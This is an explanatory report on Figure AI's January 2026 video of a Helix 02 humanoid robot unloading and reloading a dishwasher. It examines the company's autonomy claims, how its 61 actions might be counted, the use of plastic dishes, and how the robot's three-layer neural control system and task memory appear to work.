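# Figure AI's Helix 02 dishwasher demonstration of January 2026

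## What are Figure and Helix, and what came before the January 2026 video?

Helix 02 is the AI system that controls the humanoid robots of Figure, a robotics company in San Jose, California. On 27 January 2026, Figure released a four-minute video in which a robot running Helix 02 unloads a dishwasher in a full-sized kitchen, puts the dishes in cabinets, reloads the machine and starts it. In the accompanying post, *Introducing Helix 02*, Figure counted 61 actions and said that nobody had helped the robot or reset the scene during the task. Figure believed this was the longest and most complex task a humanoid robot had completed on its own. It gave no success rate, and The Decoder, in *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty*, noted the lack of data on errors or on how many attempts the footage took.

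### The company

Brett Adcock founded Figure in 2022 and runs it as chief executive. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026) reports that he had previously co-founded the recruitment marketplace Vettery and the air-taxi builder Archer Aviation, and that he hired engineers from Boston Dynamics, Tesla, Google DeepMind and Apple. In September 2025 Figure announced more than $1 billion in new funding at a valuation of $39 billion. By November 2026, according to Adcock, the company had 700 to 800 staff and "well over a thousand" robots.

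Figure makes the robots, the software that runs them and, at a plant it calls BotQ, most of the critical parts. Figure 02 appeared in the household videos of summer 2025 and worked in a trial at a BMW car plant in South Carolina. Figure 03, the robot in the January 2026 video, followed in October 2025. Figure designed it for homes, with soft textile covers, foam where a finger might get pinched, a camera in each palm and touch sensors in the fingertips.

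Adcock wants a robot in every home, and Figure's videos are partly evidence and partly advertising for that plan. As Modern Robotics & A.I. noted in December 2026, nobody has independently tested any of the company's home demonstrations. Most of this report's information about the machines therefore comes from Figure itself, along with a few reporters' accounts of their visits.

### Some terms, in a kitchen

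A humanoid robot has two legs, two arms and roughly human proportions. This shape suits kitchens because they are built for people. A robot about 1.7 metres tall can reach down to the lower rack of a dishwasher and up to a shelf of glasses without any changes to the room. But unlike a robot on a wheeled base, a robot on two legs has to keep adjusting its balance even when standing still.

In the systems this history covers, a policy controls the robot. A policy is a learned function that takes in what the robot senses and outputs its next action. If a cup is three centimetres to the left of where it was yesterday, a robot that replays a recorded motion will miss it. A policy receives an image of the cup in its new place and, if it has been trained well, outputs a reach to that place. It repeats this calculation many times a second, so if a finger nudges the cup, the next output can adjust.

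Engineers can produce a policy by imitation learning, also called learning from demonstrations. To teach a robot to put a bowl in a rack, people first do the job many times by controlling the robot's arms, while a computer records what the robot's cameras saw at each instant and which movement the person chose. Training then adjusts a neural network until, given the same images, it outputs nearly the same movements. It does this by reducing the average difference between the network's movements and the person's, which doesn't measure whether the rack gets filled or a bowl breaks. The policy handles bowls well because the people did, and it has little training data to draw on when a bowl rolls somewhere no demonstrator had to fetch it from.

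The recordings often come from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot from a distance and its hands copy the operator's movements. Teleoperation also makes robot videos hard to judge, because viewers cannot see whether someone off camera is controlling the robot. For this reason, Figure said in its January post that its videos are "fully autonomous, not teleoperated".

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a policy that takes images and worded instructions as input and outputs a robot's movements. Given the command "Pick up the ketchup", it has to match the word to one bottle on a crowded counter and output the arm, wrist and finger movements that lift it. Builders usually start from a vision-language model, which has already learned what ketchup looks like from pictures and text on the internet, so it needs robot data mainly to learn how to move.

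Loco-manipulation is walking and handling objects as one continuous behaviour, such as carrying a stack of bowls from the dishwasher to a cupboard and setting it on the shelf. The bowls shift the robot's centre of mass, which changes how it must step, and every step changes what its hands can reach. Robot builders have traditionally avoided this problem by using separate controllers for walking and grasping, so the robot walks, stops, steadies itself, reaches, grasps and then walks again. Figure considers switching between controllers slow and brittle, and built Helix 02 to avoid it.

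### Why a dishwasher is a hard test

Figure's *Helix Loads the Dishwasher*, the post that accompanied a September 2025 video, explained why loading a dishwasher is hard for a robot. Plates arrive in stacks, and the robot has to separate a plate from the stack before placing it. Wet or smooth dishes slip, and fragile ones break, so the fingertips must be precise. A glass standing upright on the counter has to go into the rack upside down, which often means picking it up with one hand, turning it and placing it with the other. The racks allow an error of about a centimetre.

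That last number matters more for dishes than for laundry. A towel folded a centimetre off is still folded, but a plate that comes down a centimetre off its slot lands on a prong. Towels are difficult in a different way, because they change shape in the hand and have no fixed place to grip.

Every load also differs from the one before, so a fixed sequence of motions would soon fail. Cups may be unfamiliar, a stack may lean, or something in the rack may be in the way, and the robot has to adapt and recover from its own collisions. This list of difficulties comes from Figure, which has an interest in making its achievement look large, but anyone who has loaded a dishwasher can check most of it. The Decoder pointed out that the dishes in the January 2026 video are plastic, which made one of the difficulties milder than it might have been.

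### The first Helix, February 2025

Figure announced the first Helix in February 2025 as a VLA for the upper body only. It controlled 35 independent movements across the wrists, individual fingers, torso and head.

Figure's *Helix* describes a design that joins two networks, because large vision-language models recognise many things but run too slowly to correct the movements of a hand closing on a glass. The larger network, with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), processed the scene and the spoken or written command seven to nine times a second and condensed both into a string of numbers. The smaller one, with 80 million parameters, combined the latest string with new camera images and output movements 200 times a second. Figure trained the two together so that the larger network learned to pass on information the smaller one could use. Helix also output an estimate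 of how much of the current task was complete, which made it easier to run one behaviour after another.

The training data consisted of about 500 hours of teleoperated behaviour. Figure generated instructions for the recordings automatically by giving the clips to another vision-language model and asking what command would have led to the action shown. It then paired the clips with these instructions for training. None of the objects used in training appeared in the tests.

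In the main demonstration, two robots put away groceries that neither had seen before. Both ran the same network, and commands in plain English directed one robot to hand a bag of cookies to the other, which was to put it in an open drawer. Figure also reported that its robots had picked up thousands of unfamiliar household objects on command, and that one reached for a toy cactus when told to "Pick up the desert item". Figure did not report how often the robots failed.

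In the same announcement, Figure argued that with ordinary imitation learning, a robot's skills grow only as fast as people collect demonstrations. A single new behaviour takes thousands of them, it said, and no company could afford to collect that many for everything that happens in a home. Helix was meant to remove this limit by letting people specify new skills by talking to the robot.

### Laundry and dishes, summer 2025

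The chores that followed came about more conventionally. In late July Adcock posted a video of a Figure 02 in his own laundry room, moving clothes from a hamper into a washing machine. New Equipment Digest's *Another Robot Wants to Do Your Laundry* (2025) praised how carefully the robot tucked in each garment, but noted that the clip ends before the door closes, the detergent goes in or the cycle starts.

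On 12 August, Figure released a video of its robot folding towels. *Wild Video Shows Humanoid Robot Effortlessly Folding Laundry* (Harrison Dupré, 2025) describes the robot taking hand towels one at a time, folding them into rectangles and piling them in a wicker basket. Figure's *Helix Learns to Fold Laundry* lists finer skills: tracing an edge with the thumb, pinching corners, untangling a towel before folding it, and putting one back after picking up two by mistake. The company said this was the first time a humanoid with multi-fingered hands had folded laundry autonomously using a single neural network that turns camera images into movement.

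The dishwasher video followed about three weeks later, and Tao (2025) reported it on 4 September in *After doing the laundry, Figure AI humanoid robot loads the dishwasher*. The robot was again a Figure 02, according to the company's announcement, which Dorn reproduced in *Humanoid Robot Autonomously Loads Dishes Into a Dishwasher Without Breaking Anything*. It separated plates from a stack and loaded them in order, passed a glass from one hand to the other to turn it, and changed its approach when the dishes started out messy. Figure added that Helix had learned to recover from bad grasps and collisions.

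Helix had earlier sorted packages for an hour in a logistics setting. Figure said it moved Helix from packages to towels by adding only a dataset, without changing the network's design or training settings. For the dishwasher, Figure again credited "just new data", with no new algorithms or task-specific engineering.

If that is right, Figure can work toward new chores by collecting more recordings. It could never cover every chore if it had to redesign its software for each one. But the same design could still require a separately trained copy for each chore. Figure did not say whether one trained network could both fold the towels and load the dishes, or how many hours of dishwasher recordings it had needed. In February, Figure itself had described collecting a fresh dataset for each chore as the old approach, which would not scale to the home. The summer videos are good evidence that one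 design can learn quite different jobs from demonstrations, but much weaker evidence that a robot will pick up a new chore because somebody asks.

Reporters who watched the robots in person saw rougher work than the videos show. TIME visited Figure's headquarters in August 2025, the month of the towel video, and watched two Figure 02 robots fold towels into baskets. More often than not, the towel caught on the rim and the robot froze. An engineer then crumpled the towel again and the sequence restarted. In a second demonstration, described in TIME's *The robot in your kitchen*, a robot loading a washer-dryer twice dropped a piece of laundry it could not pick up before succeeding on the third try.

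The newer hardware still had trouble at first. In late September, TIME photographed a Figure 03 loading a dishwasher, clearing clutter and folding clothes. TIME's *Robots Doing Dishes* (2025) reports that the robot often struggled even in that tightly controlled setting. It could load the dishwasher, but a person had to start the wash and help when something fell. These sessions, with machines still in development, were too few to give a failure rate. The problems do fit a known weakness of imitation learning, since tidy demonstrations leave out situations such as a towel on the floor. Figure told TIME that more data "fixes almost all of this". Adcock told TIME "We're not there yet" when discussing robots that could do most household jobs unaided all day.

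### What changed in January 2026

Nearly five months after the first dishwasher video, Figure demonstrated the same chore with more steps. The robot now walked to the dishwasher and emptied it before filling it, carried dishes across the room and stacked them in cabinets. It used its hip and a foot when its hands were full. It also started the wash, which a person still had to do when Figure 03 launched in October.

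Helix 02 controls the legs as well as the upper body, and it adds a third layer for balance beneath the two networks of the first Helix. It also uses signals from palm cameras and fingertip sensors, which Figure had not used with a learned policy before. Because Figure changed the robot, the network design and the training data between September and January, new data alone does not explain the difference between the two videos. Comparing them cannot show how much each change contributed.

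## What does the robot do in the four minutes?

The robot starts away from the dishwasher, which holds a clean load. According to Figure's video caption, the robot walks to the dishwasher, unloads it, crosses the room, stacks the dishes in cabinets, then loads the dishwasher and starts it. Tangermann's Futurism article, *New Helix Video Shows Robot Loading and Unloading Dishwasher Pretty Damn Well*, adds that some of the clean dishes go into drawers and that the second load is dirty.

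Even the first of these steps involves the legs. A dishwasher door hinges at the bottom, so the robot has to pull the top towards itself and follow it down almost to the floor while keeping its feet clear. The robot then has to lean over the open door or stand beside it to reach the racks.

Both arms then work together. According to Figure, the robot picks dishes up, passes them from one hand to the other, stacks them and sets them down. Stacking saves trips but makes each one harder, because the hand holds only some of the dishes and the rest can slide. The robot has to keep its grip on them while it walks, then stop close enough to the cabinet to reach the shelf. Figure says the movements in the run span four orders of magnitude, which is the difference between a finger moving one millimetre and a body moving ten metres.

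Figure names few of the objects. It gives "Carry the bowls to the counter" and "Go back to the top rack and pick up the cups" as examples of instructions that Helix 02 can follow. These fit the chore but are not a transcript of the run. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a survey of robot abilities for the research organisation Epoch AI, mentions glasses, bowls and plates in its account of Figure's dishwasher work. The survey also notes that the robot handles only larger items. The robot puts away no forks or knives, which make up a good part of most real loads and are awkward to pick up because they are thin and lie flat or tangled.

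Rivière and Denain also credit Figure's robot with adding detergent, but it isn't clear that this happens in the January video. They describe loading, unloading, adding detergent and starting a wash as parts of one demonstration, and the unloading and the start both match the January run. However, they don't identify the clip that shows the detergent, and Figure doesn't include it in its own list of steps, even though the company had an interest in a high count. The detergent may come from older footage, since Figure had also shown robots loading dishwashers in September and October 2025. It is safer to leave this step out until someone ties it to the January run.

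On the day of the release, Figure wrote on X that Helix 02 was "using the whole body to do dishes end-to-end". Roboticists often use "end-to-end" for a single trained system that runs from sensor readings to movement, and Figure uses it in that sense too. Here it seems to mean that the robot does the whole chore, which slightly overstates what it does. Figure lists no scraping, rinsing or wiping, and the wash happens after the video ends. The robot puts away one load of dishes and puts in another, so the run covers the handling after one wash and before the next.

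### The hip and the foot

When its hands are full, the robot closes a drawer with its hip, and it lifts the open dishwasher door with its foot. Most reports of the video highlighted these two moments.

A robot with full hands can close a drawer in two ways. It can put the dishes down, close the drawer with a hand and pick the dishes up again, but this adds a placement and a new grasp for every dish or stack, and each is a chance to drop something. Or it can push the drawer with another part of its body. A kitchen drawer slides level and sits at about the height of the robot's hip, so a sideways bump closes it without precise aim. An open dishwasher door lies flat and close to the ground. The robot would have to bend down with the dishes still in its grip to reach the door by hand, but its foot is already at the right height.

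Lifting the door with a foot is the riskier of the two movements, because the robot stands on one leg with its arms loaded while the door's weight presses down on the raised foot. If its hands were full then, the robot was probably carrying clean dishes away from the machine, since its hands would have been empty after it loaded the last dirty dish, but Figure doesn't give the timing.

Later retellings differ on the details. 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet GeekPark, describes the robot shutting the dishwasher with its backside. Figure and Tangermann both say the robot closed a drawer with its hip and moved the dishwasher door with its foot, and Figure's description is closest to the event.

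Tangermann reads these movements as a sign that Figure trained the system on recordings of human motion. People carrying dishes often bump drawers shut, and a system that learns from them can pick up the habit, so the robot need not have improvised. Figure doesn't say whether its demonstrators closed this drawer with a hip, or how often. The two movements do show that the robot's legs and trunk take part in the chore itself. In a robot with separate controllers for walking and grasping, the walking controller would have no need for information about a drawer.

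### Sixty-one actions

Figure says the run included "61 loco-manipulation actions, ordered correctly", but it published no list of them and no rule for counting them, so readers can't easily check the number and may misread it.

Sixty-one actions in four minutes average about 3.9 seconds each. Figure's "four minutes" is presumably rounded, and a run of three and a half to four and a half minutes would give an average between 3.4 and 4.4 seconds. That is about the time it takes to reach for a cup and lift it, or to walk a few steps, so the count is at least believable. Individual actions must vary a good deal in length, because crossing a kitchen takes longer than letting go of a bowl.

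It is unclear what counts as one of the 61 loco-manipulation actions. Taken literally, the term means that each action combines walking or shifting balance with using the hands. Ngo (2026), in *US's Figure AI humanoid robot completes longest fully autonomous task*, instead describes 61 separate "locomotion and manipulation actions", which suggests that a walk counts as one action and a grasp as another. Ngo's reading is more natural for a chore like this, but Figure has not confirmed it.

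One short stretch is enough to show how much depends on the counting. Suppose a cup is standing on the counter below an open cabinet. The robot walks to the counter, grasps the cup, transfers it to the other hand and places it on the shelf. Most people would call that four actions. Someone who counts finished errands would call it one, "put the cup away". An engineer who counts movements could find thirteen:

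- for the walk: turn, step, stop
- for the grasp: reach, close the fingers, lift
- for the transfer: bring the hands together, close the second hand, open the first
- for the placement: raise the cup, set it down, let go, draw the hand back

If the whole run consisted of stretches like this one, and Figure counted four actions in each, the same four minutes would give three very different totals.

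| What counts as one step | Steps in the stretch | Steps in the whole run | Average time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A finished errand | 1 | about 15 | 16 seconds |
| A walk, grasp, transfer or placement | 4 | 61 | 3.9 seconds |
| A single movement | 13 | about 198 | 1.2 seconds |

The robot does the same thing in every row. A company could have announced a larger number from the same video, or fifteen if it counted more strictly.

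The 61 actions Figure counted are probably smaller than its sample instructions, something like the middle row of the table. One of those instructions, "Go back to the top rack and pick up the cups", contains a walk and at least two grasps. If each action were that large, the robot would have had to finish one every four seconds, and carrying bowls to a counter alone would take most of that time.

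Some cases would stay unclear even with that unit. If the left hand holds a stack while the right hand adds a bowl to it, that could be one action or two. If a hand misses a cup and grasps it on the second try, that could also count as one grasp or two. Figure says that the run includes "implicit error recovery", which seems to mean that the robot corrects itself without switching to a separate repair routine. Figure doesn't point to any particular mistake in the run, so viewers have to look for the recoveries themselves.

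The order of the actions is also less demanding than the phrase "ordered correctly" might suggest. Some steps have to happen in sequence, since the door has to open before the rack can slide out, and clean dishes have to leave before dirty ones go in. Much of the rest can happen in any order, such as whether the bowls or the cups come out first. Many of the actions must also be similar, because picking up the third cup is much like picking up the second. The 61 actions are therefore a better measure of how long the robot kept going than of how many different things it can do. The robot still had to keep track of where it was in the job, because a single camera image of an open dishwasher with some dishes in it may not show whether the robot is emptying it or filling it.

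### Which robot is in the video?

Tangermann calls the machine Figure 02. It is almost certainly a Figure 03.

The robot is almost certainly a Figure 03, although Figure's caption identifies it only as "a Figure robot". According to the announcement, Helix 02 uses palm cameras and fingertip sensors that were introduced with Figure 03, so an older robot without them could not supply all of the software's inputs. The Decoder also traced the hardware to Figure 03, and Notebookcheck's *Musk pegs Optimus better than Chinese robots*, published two days after the video, includes a picture from Figure captioned as showing an "F.03 robot" running Helix 02.

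The confusion probably comes from the names. Helix 02 is the second version of the software and Figure 02 is the second version of the body, but Helix 02 runs on the third version of the body. Ngo even called the robot itself Helix 02. The September 2025 dishwasher video probably added to the confusion, because the robot in it was a Figure 02.

### What "autonomous" rules out

Figure describes the run as fully autonomous and adds several more specific claims, each of which excludes a different kind of help.

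"No human intervention" is a broader claim than "not teleoperated", which rules out only a remote operator. It also means that nobody in the room handed the robot a dropped cup, straightened a jammed rack or pressed the start button. Figure 03 still needed that kind of help at its launch, TIME reported.

"No resets" means that nobody repositioned the dishes or the robot so it could retry a failed step. Engineers routinely reset robots this way during testing, and a video that cuts out the resets can make several attempts look like one smooth performance.

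"Reset" has a second meaning in coverage of a later demonstration. In May 2026 Figure livestreamed its robots sorting packages with Helix 02, and Particle.news' *Figure AI Says Helix-02 Humanoids Pass 24-Hour Fully Autonomous Run* reports that the software triggered an automatic reset whenever the robot got stuck. That kind of reset involves no person, so a run could include several and still be autonomous. Figure didn't define the term in January, but next to "no human intervention" it most naturally refers to people restoring the scene.

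Figure also says that the robot worked "entirely from onboard sensors". That excludes cameras on the kitchen walls and markers that would tell the robot exactly where each cupboard is. The computing could still have happened elsewhere, because a robot can send its camera images to a computer in the next room. Adcock did address this for the May livestream, telling Bloomberg Television that Helix 02 was running fully onboard with no remote human involvement.

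All of these claims concern the run itself and leave open what happened beforehand. Someone may have chosen the dishes, spaced them out in the racks and left a drawer open at a convenient width. The robot may have practised in this kitchen. Figure may have filmed earlier attempts that failed, and it doesn't say how many. It also doesn't say what instruction started the robot, or whether it was a single request or something more detailed. None of this would make the word "autonomous" false, because the word describes only whether the robot had help during the run.

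Elon Musk, whose company Tesla is developing a rival humanoid, treated these two issues as one in November 2026 when he said that most humanoid demonstrations were staged. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., his example was a robot that could no longer find an apple once its table had moved. Such a robot is autonomous, because nobody is steering it, but it depends on objects staying in the same place. Adcock answered five days later with a 41-second clip in which a Figure 03 picks up an apple and finds it again after a person has moved the table. The clip is a fair reply to Musk's example, but it came ten months after the kitchen video and doesn't show how carefully Figure had arranged the dishes in the earlier video.

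### Is there any reason to suspect a hidden operator?

During Figure's May livestream, after the dishwasher demonstration, some viewers took certain hand gestures as signs that a person was controlling the robot. Bloomberg's *Robotics CEO vows no intervention in humanoids’ viral trial run* (2026) quotes Adcock's denial: "There’s absolutely no teleoperation into this". Adcock said the robot raises its left hand out of the way every time it turns left to fetch packages.

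Anyone could check that explanation, since the stream had been running for about 50 hours when Adcock gave the interview. A movement that recurs so regularly looks more like a learned habit than an operator's incidental gesture. This isn't proof, and the stream showed packages on a conveyor belt, not dishes, but the software is the same. Secretly steering the robot for two days would have taken shifts of operators who all made the same odd gesture.

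Ars Technica's *The skeptic's guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet* quotes Dipam Patel, a robotics researcher at Purdue University, who recommends taking any demonstration "with a very big pinch of salt" unless the company explicitly calls it completely autonomous. Figure did so in January for the dishwasher run and the shorter videos released with it. Viewers still have to take the company's word for this, but it is reasonable to treat the run as autonomous. A plain statement that could later turn out to be false is a bigger commitment than a vague one, and no evidence has emerged that a person controlled the robot in the kitchen.

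Patel also suggests checking the playback speed, because robots are usually slow and companies often speed up their videos. Figure doesn't mention the playback speed in its announcement, but it describes the task as lasting four minutes. The video is also four minutes long, so it runs at normal speed if Figure's description is accurate. Rivière and Denain seem to have assumed that it does. They complain about sped-up footage of other companies' robots, but for Figure's dishwasher work they only estimate the pace, at roughly 40% slower than a person.

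It is less certain whether the video is a single unedited shot, because Figure does not say. Figure calls the run a "continuous 4-minute task" and a "continuous behavior", but both phrases describe what the robot did, and a film crew can record a continuous performance from several angles and cut between them. If a cut hid a pause, Figure's claim of a continuous run without resets would be untrue, so here too the viewer relies on Figure's word.

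### Plastic dishes and a video of glassware

Figure writes that the robot walks "while holding delicate objects", but the dishes in the video are plastic, as The Decoder and one of Figure's competitors noticed.

Tony Zhao is co-founder and chief executive of Sunday Robotics, which is developing a home robot called Memo. 极客公园 reports that after Figure released Helix 02, Zhao asked why the company had shown its robot handling only plastic tableware. Adcock responded by posting a video of a robot handling glassware.

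Zhao's question was a good one, but Zhao also had a commercial reason to ask it. When Sunday launched its wheeled robot, Memo, The Rundown Robotics reported that the company was presenting it as a helper that can handle delicate glassware and do the dishes. A question about glass therefore drew attention to something that Sunday advertised and that Figure's video lacked.

Plastic dishes make the job easier. They are light, so a stack of bowls pulls less on the arms and disturbs the robot's balance less. A plastic cup gives a little when the fingers close too hard, while a thin glass may crack. Clear glass is also harder to make out on camera because the background shows through it. Most importantly, plastic lets a less accurate robot make small mistakes and still finish the four minutes. A plastic cup survives a knock against the edge of a shelf, but a wine glass might break, and somebody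 would then have to clear up the pieces, which would end any run without human intervention.

Rivière and Denain write that Figure's robot moves "glasses", and Figure described a glass passing from hand to hand in September 2025. Neither description proves that the robot was holding something breakable, because "glass" can mean a tumbler of any material.

Adcock's video reply is better evidence on that point, since it was meant to show glassware. But 极客公园 mentions it in only one sentence, without giving a date or saying what the robot did with the glass. Picking up a tumbler while standing still is much easier than carrying a stack of them across a kitchen and closing a drawer with a hip on the way. To answer Zhao fully, Figure would have had to repeat the four-minute demonstration with glass and china, and 极客公园 doesn't say that Adcock's video shows this.

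## How does the robot decide what to do and move its hands?

Helix 02 divides the work of finding a dish, grasping it and carrying it to the right place among three neural networks that run at different speeds. System 2, the slowest, takes in the scene and any instructions in words and outputs a goal. System 1 combines the goal with the latest sensor readings and outputs a target position for every joint 200 times a second. System 0 turns those targets into motor commands 1,000 times a second and keeps the robot upright. The names System 1 and System 2 come from psychology, where they refer to fast, automatic thinking and slow, deliberate thinking.

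### From an instruction to a goal

System 2 links words to things in the kitchen. In the first Helix, it was an open-source vision-language model. Helix 02 also started from a pretrained vision-language model, according to 华尔街见闻's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, a Chinese news article about a later version of the system.

System 2 outputs a latent goal, a list of numbers that represents what the robot should do, instead of the words an ordinary vision-language model would output. No engineer chose what each number means. In the first Helix, the numbers got their meaning from training. When System 1's movements differed from the human demonstrator's, the training procedure adjusted System 1 and traced the error back through the list to adjust System 2 as well. Over many examples, System 2 learned to output lists that led System 1 to make the right movements. Figure doesn't say whether it trained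 Helix 02's System 1 and System 2 together in this way.

Some other robots pass words between the layers instead of numbers. *MEM* (Torne, Pertsch and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the robotics company Physical Intelligence in which the upper layer writes out the next step, such as picking up a bowl, and the lower layer takes that sentence as input. If the robot goes to the wrong cupboard, an engineer can read the sentence and see whether the goal or the movement was wrong. A list of numbers is much harder to check, but it may hold details that a short sentence would leave out, such as which side of a bowl to grasp.

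The first Helix updated its goal seven to nine times a second, so System 1 output between 22 and 29 sets of movements for each new goal. By the time System 1 used a goal, the camera image it was based on was already slightly old, so Figure built the same delay into the training. The delay does little harm, because "carry the bowls" remains a good goal for many seconds. But a slipping bowl can move in a fraction of a second, so System 1 needs its own camera images.

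### From a goal to joint targets

System 1 is a transformer, the type of neural network that underlies most large language models. In the first Helix, one part of System 1 turned the camera images into lists of numbers, and the transformer processed these together with the goal. This let the goal affect which parts of the image mattered. If the goal is about bowls, for example, the cups in the same rack should have little influence on where the hand goes.

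According to Figure, System 1 in Helix 02 takes input from head cameras, palm cameras, fingertip touch sensors and proprioception, the robot's sensing of its own joint positions and movement. It outputs joint targets, which are the positions that the joints in the legs, torso, head, arms, wrists and fingers should move to next.

Helix 02's main addition is control of the legs. The first Helix controlled only the upper body. Figure's *Project Go-Big* describes an intermediate step, in which one network controlled the hands and output a walking speed and direction but didn't set the leg joints. In Helix 02, a single network controls the fingers and sets targets for the knees.

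At 200 sets of targets a second, a four-minute run takes 48,000 sets, or nearly 800 for each of the 61 actions, though these aren't all separate decisions. Figure's *Scaling Helix*, a 2025 post about package sorting, explains that the robot's policy originally made one observation, output a short series of movements (called an action chunk), and only then observed again. Long chunks make motion smooth but reactions slow, because the robot is partly acting on an old observation.

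Figure hasn't published the chunk length for Helix 02. A later Figure post, *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy*, describes a two-minute run as "thousands of consecutive correct decisions" and mentions predictions that change "tens of times per second". Two minutes at 200 decisions a second would be 24,000 decisions, so the wording fits a few dozen new decisions a second better than 200. These are loose phrases in a promotional post about a different chore, so they can't settle the question.

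### A bowl on its way to the counter

One of Figure's sample instructions for Helix 02 is "Carry the bowls to the counter." Figure hasn't published the networks' outputs for it, but the design implies roughly the following.

System 2 takes in the sentence and a camera image of an open dishwasher with bowls in the rack, and outputs a latent goal. The goal doesn't have to specify footsteps or how to coordinate the arms and legs, because System 1 handles both.

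System 1 takes in that goal and its own, newer images. Suppose the nearest bowl is low and to the left. The first targets bend the trunk, move the left arm down and open the fingers. Five milliseconds later, the next set moves everything a little further. If the rack rolls a centimetre while the arm is moving, the bowl appears in a new place in the next image System 1 uses, and the targets shift to match.

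As the hand reaches the bowl, the head camera becomes much less useful because the back of the hand covers the rim and the side of the bowl covers the fingertips behind it. From above, a good grasp and a near miss can look the same. The palm camera faces the bowl from a few centimetres away, so it can show whether the rim is between the thumb and the fingers. When the fingers touch the bowl, the touch readings rise and the finger joints stop moving. In the training recordings, this combination would usually come just before a lift, so System 1 outputs targets that raise the arm.

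As the robot then walks, each set of targets from System 1 both keeps the fingers closed and moves the legs. If the bowl starts to slide, the touch readings can change before the slip is visible to the head camera, and the next targets can tighten the grip. When the counter takes the bowl's weight, the load on the fingers drops, and System 1 can output targets that open the hand.

### What the palm cameras and fingertips add

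Figure put a wide-angle camera in each palm for when something blocks the main cameras, and it gives reaching into a cabinet as an example. This happens often in the kitchen run, because each time the robot puts a cup on a shelf, its own arm and the cup come between its head and the spot where the cup has to go. An object held tightly against the hand can cover the palm camera too, but touch sensing still works then.

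According to Figure, each fingertip sensor detects forces as small as three grams, about the weight of a paperclip. The sensor can therefore register a finger brushing against a cup before the finger pushes the cup over. Figure also says the sensors allow Helix to distinguish a secure grip from one that is about to slip. It doesn't report how accurately the sensors measure stronger forces, or how often System 1 prevents a slip.

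It is also unclear how much the new palm cameras and touch sensors helped with the dishes, because Figure hasn't published a comparison in which the robot does the same chore without them. The older Figure 02 had neither when it loaded a dishwasher in September 2025, so at least part of the chore is possible without them.

The closest available measurement of the effect of touch comes from package sorting. Figure gave System 1 a history of the robot's recent positions and information about the forces it was applying, which is a cruder sense of touch. The robot stopped stalling and controlled its grip on boxes better, and the share of barcodes it turned the right way on the first pass rose to 94%. Figure describes only the combined effect of the two additions, so touch may account for only part of the gain.

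Figure released four shorter clips with the dishwasher video to show off the hands. They are separate demonstrations and not part of the four-minute run:

- The robot unscrews a bottle cap while holding the bottle steady.
- It takes a single pill out of a medicine organiser.
- It pushes the plunger of a syringe to dispense 5 millilitres.
- It picks small metal parts out of a cluttered box. The parts came from Figure's own factory.

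These clips are a harder test of the hands than the kitchen is, because a fingertip can completely hide a pill but not a bowl. Figure describes the syringe task as dispensing "exactly 5 ml", but gives no measured volume or margin of error. It also gives no success rate for any of the four tasks, and doesn't say whether the same trained copy of the network handled both the pill and the dishes.

### How does the robot keep track of the chore?

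A robot that can grasp any bowl still needs to do the steps in the right order. If it loses track halfway through, it might put clean cups back into the rack it took them from. Figure says that Helix 02 "maintains task state across minutes of execution" and that it recovers from errors implicitly, but doesn't explain how. There are at least three ways to keep track of a task, and a robot could combine them.

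The simplest way to keep track of a long chore is to look at the current state of the kitchen. If the dishwasher is closed, the policy opens it. If the rack is full of clean dishes, it unloads them, and if the robot is holding a cup, it puts the cup on a shelf. A policy that responds correctly to each of these views can complete the chore without storing anything about the past. If a cup slips back into the rack, the next image shows it there and the policy outputs another reach, which would look exactly like "implicit error recovery".

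Torne and colleagues note that many of the best vision-language-action models act only on what the robot senses at that moment. Dai, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *RoboMME* that policies without any memory already score highly on most older robot benchmarks, even on tasks with several steps, because the objects show what has been done so far.

The method fails when two moments look alike but require different actions, as with the half-full rack that the robot should first empty and later fill. But the robot might tell these moments apart by the food on the second load's dirty plates or by the number of dishes left on the counter. Four minutes of correctly ordered actions therefore don't prove that the robot remembers anything.

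A second way is to give the policy a history of what it has sensed, but this often makes robots perform worse. *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which policies that used camera images did worse with a history than without one, and says that many researchers left history out as a result. *BPP* (2026) describes one cause, the copycat problem. In a demonstration, a person's next movement is usually much like the last one. A network that gets the recent past as input can therefore do well in training by continuing the previous movement, and it learns to pay too little attention to the scene. In the kitchen, a robot with this problem might keep lifting after the bowl has fallen out of its hand.

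Figure has successfully used a history of past inputs at least once, for package sorting. It gave System 1 a short-term visual memory that combined information from recent video frames, so the robot could keep track of which sides of a package it had already checked for a label. Figure reports that this removed unnecessary turns and saved about half a second per package. The recent robot positions gave the policy information about how long it had been in one state, which stopped the stalling.

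Figure doesn't say whether Helix 02 kept this memory. If it did, the robot could keep track of a bowl while an arm blocks its view, but a memory of "recent" frames probably wouldn't go back to the start of the chore. Sorting packages didn't require a longer memory, because each package took about four seconds and the robot could then forget it.

The third way is to keep track in System 2. Figure says that System 2 handles the "sequencing" of behaviours and outputs a series of goals. The company's sample instructions also read like consecutive steps: walk to the dishwasher and open it, carry the bowls, go back for the cups. The first Helix already output an estimate of its progress. With such an estimate, the system could move on to the cups when the bowls reached 100%, and its place in the list would serve as its memory. It isn't known whether Helix 02 still has this output, or who or what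 produces the list.

*MEM* describes a more capable version of this. Its upper layer keeps a summary in plain language and rewrites it as the work goes on. In one example, the summary records that the robot has put a plate in the cabinet and moved to the counter. Once the robot picks up a bowl, the summary includes that too. The lower layer has a separate memory of recent images, which covered up to 54 seconds in the experiments.

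Torne and colleagues tested the system on kitchen jobs that required up to 15 minutes of memory, with ten attempts per job or recipe. They also tested it with one kind of memory removed at a time. Without the recent images, the robot could get stuck washing the same plate because it couldn't track how long it had been washing. Without the summary, it lost track of earlier steps and didn't close doors it had opened. The version with both kinds of memory did clearly better than the versions with only one.

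The summary also worked better when it left out failures. A log of every instruction did much worse, because a robot that misses a bowl twice produces a log with "pick up bowl" three times in a row. The human demonstrations rarely contained such repetition, so the network had little training on it. Recent images, however, are useful because they include failures. A policy with no memory tends to repeat a missed grasp, but one that has the failed attempt in its input can learn to reach lower.

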